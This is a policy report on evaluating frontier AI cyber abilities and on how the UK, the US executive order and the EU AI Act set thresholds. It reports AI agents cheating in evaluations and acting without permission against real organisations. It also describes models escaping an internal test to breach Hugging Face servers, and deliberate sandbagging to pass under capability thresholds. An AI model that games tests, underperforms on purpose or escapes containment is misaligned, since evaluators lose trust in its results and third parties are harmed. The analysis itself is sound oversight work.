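Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

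The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between one generation of models and the next, so the range never showed gradual progress. Models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, so they roughly double while a range like this is being built. Its designers have to set the difficulty for models that don't exist yet, and if they set it too high, every attempt will fail for months.

The two models that solved Zero Energy still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168. These measures have no ceiling at 100%, but they don't show whether the newer model could break into a network that the older one couldn't.

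AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary user could do. They do support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework.

More realistic tests also bring new problems. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. It later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then tightened the security of its testing systems.

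### How a token budget changes the score and the trend

An agent uses tokens as it plans, runs commands, reads the results and corrects its mistakes, so testers have to limit how many it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper.

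A small token budget makes a model look weaker because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, and found that the number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. No model finished The Last Ones, which takes a person 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens are enough for a task of about an hour and 40 minutes, and 50 million are enough for a 33-hour task. The tester records a failure when the tokens run out, even if the agent was making good progress.

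The rate varies a lot between tasks and models, and Mythos Preview finished even the longest narrow tasks within 2.5 million tokens. But a fixed budget always cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

A small token budget makes the trend look slower because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The next table uses AISI's figures for the frontier in July 2026 and its earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time to calculate the implied horizons of the best model a year before.

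| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Effect of the larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model a year earlier (calculated) | 20 minutes | 49 minutes | 2.4 times |
| Best model in July 2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 2.9 months | |

Testing with the small budget misses more than half of the older model's horizon and six-sevenths of the newer one's, so it also misses much of the progress between them. A planner forecasting when models will reliably complete a cyber task that takes an expert a 40-hour week would get March 2028 from the small-budget figures (a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 4.7 months), but November 2026 from the larger-budget ones (14 hours, doubling every 2.9 months). Most readers of a benchmark score never see the choice of budget, which changes this forecast by 16 months.

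The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May. AISI found that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software-engineering benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

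A fixed budget treats every model alike, but this advantage weakens over time because the same money buys more tokens each year. For judging danger, the relevant budget is the one an attacker could afford. A typical solution to Zero Energy costs $168, which would stop very few attackers. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out a "minimum informative budget" for each model, beyond which extra tokens no longer let it solve harder tasks.

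### The money, by date

In April 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the institute that November, so the founding money came before the institute had tested anything. When it set up the institute, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, a condition that doesn't mention any test score.

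| Date | Public money | Test results at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Initial £100 million for the taskforce | None; testing began in November 2023 |
| April 2025 | 20 grants for protecting society from AI risks, of up to £200,000 each | Joint UK and US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, published in late 2024 |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project launched with £15 million | Trends not yet public |
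| December 2025 | | Cyber task length doubling every 8 months |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project's first 60 grants; total funding £27 million | Doubling time cut to 4.7 months, published in May |

The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI announced the project's first grants on 19 February 2026, the same month it shortened its estimate of the doubling time. The timing is little evidence that the new estimate led to the grants, because the project had opened seven months earlier and concerns how models behave rather than how well they can attack a network. New partners also joined that month, so not all of the £27 million is British public money. The total is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

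Publication dates do not reliably show what ministers knew. Until December 2025, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 4.7-month estimate was three months old when it was published. Officials could have used such results in a budget negotiation without any public sign. AISI said in May that it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, but it did not link a specific sum of money to any doubling time. The results came too late to influence the founding allocation, but they could have influenced later budgets.

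The results had a more visible effect on official advice. In December 2026, when AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that it told them to reassess their resilience immediately. Such advice can follow a test within days, but the organisations receiving it must pay for the work themselves.

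### An AI bill or international principles first

A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 22 September, Burnham committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

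AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's part in this. It justifies the work on the grounds that rapid progress in recent months has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear while a model is still in development. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Burnham gave a related reason on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office published a warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Cyber ranges don't measure this ability, and Anthropic's difficulties with its AI-research threshold showed that no other test measures it well.

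AISI's trends give different estimates of how far models' cyber capabilities would advance during a year of negotiation. In 12 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 3-fold with the eight-month doubling time from the Trends Report, 6-fold with a doubling time of 4.7 months, and 17-fold with the 2.9 months implied by the larger token budget. A minister who had read only the Trends Report would have good reason to think there was time for international talks.

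Downloadable models set a firmer deadline for regulation because no law can recall the copies after release. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of these models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag was longest on the ranges, at about seven months. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if that lag holds, a model that anyone can download could solve Zero Energy around April 2027. A bill introduced after a year of international talks would come too late to affect that release.

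An earlier bill could require companies to give AISI access to models before release, instead of relying on a particular score. That duty would last longer than a score threshold, because AISI could replace its tests whenever models saturated them. If Parliament had made success on The Last Ones a legal threshold when AISI first described that range in March 2026, a model would have crossed it the following month. The duty would also stop companies that expect an embarrassing result from declining to take part, as they can now.

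## The US executive order that made a classified benchmark a regulatory threshold

Britain has not tied any legal duty to a score on AISI's cyber tests. The United States came closer on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs federal agencies to test AI models for advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government early access to covered models. The tests and the threshold are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many models are above the threshold or whether the tests still distinguish between them.

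### The text of the order

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the programme. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which collects electronic intelligence) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). The Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the civilian side of government, has only a consulting role.

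The agencies had to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
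- help the government choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30-day period comes before the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The order sets no budget, but it gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for developers of AI tools that detect software flaws. It also sets no date for revising the threshold, and only the word "maintain" suggests that anyone should revise it. The benchmarking concerns only cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model on the grounds that it could speed up AI research or help a novice make a biological weapon.

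### What prompted the order

The administration had been moving towards testing for weeks. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes agreements that let CAISI test the three companies' models in classified environments before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, and calls it a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

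*New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), links the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. The best-known of these models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic released it only to a handful of partners, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. The same month, it became the first model to solve one of AISI's cyber ranges.

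Officials may have seen that result, but the order names no model, test or score. Its opening section mentions only "new national security considerations". Mythos therefore looks like a reason for urgency rather than a measurement that set a date. The flaws it found were in real software, which makes them more persuasive than a benchmark score. They are also harder to turn into a threshold, because the number of flaws a model finds depends on which programs it searches and how long it runs.

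The length of the review period doesn't seem to be based on a measurement either. The White House withdrew an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered for the signing. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the administration had been considering a 90-day review period before it settled on 30 days. No published test result from those weeks explains the change.

At the two rates implied by AISI's results, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows by 16 to 27% in 30 days and by 55 to 100% in 90 days. A developer that waited 90 days could release a model that can only complete cyber tasks half as long as those its competitors' newest systems can handle.

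The 30-day review period is long enough to run existing tests, but AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build. If a new model passes every test the NSA has, the agency can't build a harder one before the review ends, and a 90-day period would also have been too short.

### Public cyber tests in the summer of 2026

Three weeks before the agencies' deadline, The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reported that the public tests were nearly useless for judging the best models. Armadin, a firm David Slater co-founded, uses AI agents to probe clients' security. Its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 the team had dismissed the benchmarks as "totally saturated". Most of these tests were narrow puzzles, such as finding one old flaw in one program. AISI had the same experience with its own narrow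 tasks.

Newer tests use realistic attacks. In late June the security laboratory Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, launched a benchmark of complete offensive tasks, including breaking into a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing firm Vals AI were building rival benchmarks. Anthropic, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, announced another benchmark that would score how much harm a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) makes possible, as well as whether it works.

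These tests have better construct validity, since passing them requires something closer to a real attack. But they don't necessarily last longer, as AISI's Zero Energy range was also realistic and the best models had saturated it by December. Slater also thinks that even the surviving tests measure only "bare bones fundamentals" and are far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

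The NSA's test may be much harder than any of these and may draw on knowledge of real attacks that no company has. But its designers, like AISI's, have to set its difficulty for models that don't exist yet.

### How a fixed threshold comes to cover every new model

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 70. When the agency sets it, the best model scores 72 and the others score between 40 and 60, so the threshold picks out one model. A year later, every new model scores between 95 and 99. All of them are covered, so the label "covered frontier model" no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

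The agency needs new tasks because the test is saturated. Raising the threshold would not be enough, since scores near the ceiling depend too much on chance. A model that succeeds on 97% of such tasks in the long run would reach a new threshold of 97 in about 65% of test runs, and a slightly weaker model that succeeds on 95% would reach it in about 26%. The agency could therefore designate the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

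Covering every new model can be reasonable. If a score of 70 marks a real danger, every model above 70 deserves a review, just as every new airliner has to pass the same safety tests. The difficulty is then the number of reviews. The next table assumes that five developers each release a model every six weeks and that each review takes the full 30 days.

| Share of releases covered | Reviews a year | Average number of models under review at once |
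| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 11 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 43 | 3.6 |

An agency staffed to review one model at a time would have to divide its experts among three or four. A saturated test would not help it decide which model needs the most attention. Each developer would have a model under review for 30 of every 42 days.

A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as the world around it changes. Companies fix the flaws that a given model can find, so the same ability does less damage a year later. Weaker developers also catch up. If the NSA had set its threshold at Mythos Preview's level of ability, which Anthropic announced in April, AISI's estimate of the lag implies that downloadable models would have reached it between August and November.

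The framework reportedly exempts open models. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit for the framework's release, summarizes what people briefed on the framework told Axios. A covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define either part. Once an open model passes the threshold, delaying a closed model of equal ability gives defenders little extra time, because attackers can already download the open one. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which would at least allow a review before release.

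### The interventions that came before the benchmark

The government acted on particular models well before the August deadline. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that the directive relied on an export-control power the government had never used to restrict access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit access to its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

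The records the government later listed in court fit this order of events. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, 36 days before the date on the finished framework. The NSA may have had its threshold ready more than a month early, officials may have treated a model as covered before any threshold existed, or the government may have applied the term "covered" in hindsight when it listed the records. In the last two cases, a judgment about a known model preceded the benchmark.

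That is a reason to doubt that a benchmark score decided which models the government restricted in June. As a written test, the benchmark could still make later decisions more consistent.

### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies met their deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the White House would not disclose the final contents. A White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August, officials went through it with invited companies in Washington. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, leaving researchers and US allies to guess how the programme worked.

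According to leaked details, officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. During the review, the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms for taking part and the legal basis. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first release, in mid-September, as 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. On 30 October, the government refused to release anything from a further 30 records, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information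 on AI Testing Framework*.

| What outsiders would need to know | Status after the October letter |
| --- | --- |
| The tests and the threshold | Classified under the order |
| The framework (7 pages, dated 31 July) | Withheld, partly on national-security grounds |
| The trusted partners (28 messages, 46 pages) | Withheld as national-security and confidential business information |
| The legal basis (a 7-page draft of the order, dated 24 May) | Withheld as legal advice and internal discussion |
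| Which models are covered | Not disclosed |

The national-security exemption applies to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework in August. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

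Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, calls the programme a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asks which models it covers, who has seen the framework and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question affects Britain directly, because AISI depends on voluntary access before release. Under the order, even trusted partners may have to wait up to 30 days for a covered model. If AISI isn't a trusted partner, a company that follows the framework might withhold the model from it for even longer.

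The events of June are the main evidence for Conner's description. A developer that declines a voluntary review knows the government has already used other means to stop two models at 90 minutes' notice. According to the commentary on Mondaq, participation will probably also be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

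The White House rejects the description. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, and a clause in the order rules out using section 3 as authority for a licence. A developer that ignores the framework does not violate the order.

Companies are in one way worse off under Executive Order 14409 than they would be under a licensing law. A licensing law would normally state its criteria and allow an appeal, but the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on developers in June. Whether it also describes the finished framework depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to take part, and no such case seems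 to be public.

The NSA's role in the programme has become clearer than the rules. On 27 August, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing, though its deputy director would not say which companies were participating. The NSA wants access to all models partly because of the method, although this sounds like an expansion of the order. The agency can't know that a model is below the threshold until it has tested it. A threshold based on a test score therefore requires some access to every plausible candidate, even if only a few go on to a full review.

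### Did CAISI have to stop publishing?

CAISI could have publicly checked the classified test by publishing its own evaluations of the same models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department appears to have confirmed the instruction.

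The evidence that some publishing stopped is firmer. On 13 August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary in a letter why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also criticized CAISI's lack of a permanent leader. The letter doesn't establish that anyone ordered a halt to all of CAISI's reports. Commerce had earlier removed its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported, but this doesn't show that the testing ended. CAISI most likely published less after the order, for reasons that officials have not explained.

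### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train for. This usually matters because having test tasks in the training data inflates scores, but developers may also want low scores if crossing the threshold brings a 30-day delay. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them while keeping the same ability elsewhere. Publishing the tasks could also reveal weaknesses in real systems or show attackers which abilities the government can't yet detect.

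These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. One critic of the programme, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

Secrecy does not prevent saturation. The few private tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied were about as saturated as the public ones, and models can saturate any test by getting better at the work. Developers may also be able to infer the classified threshold, because they can ask whether models still in development are covered. If a developer submitted a series of increasingly capable versions, each yes or no could halve the threshold's possible range. Five such answers would narrow a 100-point range to about three points. The NSA can limit this by restricting how often a developer may ask.

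Making a benchmark public helps most with finding its faults. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months before OpenAI reported how many of its problems were defective. A classified test can have the same kinds of defects, but far fewer people can notice them. If a task rejects correct solutions, the model's score is too low, and a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

Outside evaluators also need to know what the government's test leaves out. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, which found that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that evaluators working on this kind of failure can't know whether the federal framework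 tests for it. A benchmark of cyber ability might well miss it, since the ability to break into a system is different from the tendency to do so without permission.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its errors. To get an outside check without publishing the tasks, FAS proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and Department of Defense contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision. FAS also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish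 criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or utility could find out whether it qualifies.

FAS admits that its proposal would make the process slower and more expensive. The centres also depend on the government for funding, which could make them reluctant to criticize the NSA, and the public would still have to trust the assessors. The government could also publish three facts at little risk: when it last revised the threshold, what share of newly tested models exceeded it, and whether any model had passed every task. None of these would help a developer train for the test, but together they would show whether the test had saturated.

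### Triggers in Congress and in the autumn accord

Legislation could avoid test scores altogether by regulating developers according to their size. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarizes a draft bill that two House members, one from each party, released in June. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A trigger based on size can't saturate, but it can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators would also have to define "large", which they could do by revenue or by the computing power used in training.

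The administration continued to prefer agreements. On 29 September it announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which centres on independent audits and internal controls. The commitments apply to the companies that signed, regardless of how their models score on benchmarks.

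Congress had not enacted a federal framework by early December 2026. If it keeps a test-based trigger, it could add the revision rule that the executive order lacks. An annual review would be simple, but two generations of models might saturate the test between reviews. A law could instead require the NSA to replace the test's tasks, and tell the congressional intelligence committees, whenever more than half of the models it tested in the previous six months exceeded the threshold.

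## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and legal calendar

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, relies mainly on a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, whereas applying the classified US threshold requires testing a finished model. Training compute also has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a benchmark does, but a fixed threshold can still stop distinguishing between models. The Act also uses benchmarks for cases where training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

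### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", meaning possible harm to public health, security or society on a large scale. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, provides two ways for a model to enter the stricter class:

- It has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
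- The European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

For the second route, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* first lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data and the training compute. The annex also includes a model's reach, and *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) points out that it includes benchmarks too.

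The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a better model comes out, while the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. A saturated benchmark is enough if the developer's model scores 70% when the best models score 97%, but it doesn't help if the model is only slightly behind.

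Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. In July 2026 the article still set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations and listed no benchmarks.

### The arithmetic of 10²⁵

Erben, Negele and colleagues, outside experts who wrote a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommend a standard approximation for training compute:

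C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
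| Invented model with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Invented model with 400 billion parameters, a tenth of them active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The third model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is about as large as Llama but needs less than a tenth of the computation. The 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The approximation is good enough for this purpose, since a more detailed calculation for Llama gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

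A regulator can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which xAI had by July 2024, would take three days. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so a run that reaches 10²⁵ operations is no longer exceptional.

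The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a compute threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after about a year and a half. Every new frontier model then exceeds the threshold, just as every new model passes a saturated test. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the Act's threshold to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If growth continued at the same pace, the new threshold would be out of date in another year and a half.

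### More ability from the same training compute

Better algorithms and data create the opposite problem. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2025 and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. In 2026, a developer could reproduce the abilities that worried the law's drafters with a ninth of the computation, and the presumption would not apply.

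The same fixed threshold can therefore be too low to single out the newest models and too high to catch older abilities. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose, and Erben and colleagues list that as an open question. The Act's definition is a reason to raise it, because high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better model comes out, unless defences have improved.

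Developers also improve models after the main training run. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. In an earlier experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute.

Computation at run time doesn't count towards the threshold. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone made the best models' time horizon seven times as long. Two copies of one model with different token budgets can therefore have the same legal status despite very different abilities.

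The counting rules also leave room for choice. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the total could be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, though they admit that a developer could hide computation this way. They would also exclude the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the Act's recital 111 lists generating such data among the methods that enhance a model.

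### The Joint Research Centre's review of benchmarks

The JRC's researchers are wary of measuring ability directly, the obvious alternative if compute is an imperfect proxy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups.

| Problem | Example from the review |
| --- | --- |
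| Poor data and documentation | A model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the chest drains used to treat them |
| Weak construct validity | Four fairness benchmarks left terms such as "stereotype" undefined |
| Neglect of social context | Most clinical benchmarks did not match the needs that doctors stated |
| Narrow scope | Safety tests deal almost exclusively with English |
| Commercial roots | Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors |
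| Gaming | GPT-4 solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 and none published later |
| Popularity mistaken for quality | Benchmarks can become standard because a model launched with them was popular |
| Saturation | Several prominent tests are older than chat-based models |
| Unknown dangers | Asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output its training data |

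Gaming matters most for the Act, because a developer can avoid the stricter duties if its model scores low. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones.

The review also lists laws that rely on benchmarks or probably will. In the AI Act, benchmarks are relevant to the accuracy and security of high-risk systems as well as to general-purpose models, and the preprint by Eriksson and colleagues adds that two of the Act's advisory bodies are expected to help develop these benchmarks. Besides the Act, the review names a since-revoked US executive order on AI, US export rules for AI technology, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The last two require large platforms to audit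 their algorithms, and the reviewers expect benchmarks to become part of those audits.

The researchers conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" give policymakers the assurances they want. These views are their own and do not bind the Commission.

### A proposal to replace compute with scores

The JRC also published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), which proposes a threshold based on benchmarks. It combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one weighted score and compares that with a reference model's score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. The paper's example multiplies the share of correct answers on each of four tests by a weight, adds the results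 and subtracts 5.25.

| Test | Content | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 2.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | The hardest part of GPQA | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest part of MATH | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 1.98 |

With GPT-4o as the reference model, the threshold is 0.99. A model that scored 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four tests would get 1.37 and count as having high-impact capabilities. One that scored 65%, 45%, 50% and 85% would get 0.74 and would not count.

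Saturation does little harm as long as the reference model is old. A model with 95% on every test gets 4.39, and the regulator only needs to know that this is above the threshold of 0.99. But the legal standard is the capability of the most advanced models, so the reference model has to be replaced as they improve, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend an update every six months. If the reference model scored 96% on every test, the threshold would be 4.49. The model with 95% would fall short by 0.1 points, and luck in the choice of questions could decide its legal status.

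The proposal would drop a benchmark as saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. Under this rule, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified would both have stayed in use after they stopped being informative, because their faulty questions kept the best scores well below 100%. The regulator could lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but only after someone had found them.

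Some of the proposed tests were nearly saturated before the plan came out. According to the plan, HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro was possibly close to it. The plan also suggested two tests of AI agents, including a 50-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified. On 50 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the sample would save money but would hide most differences between leading models.

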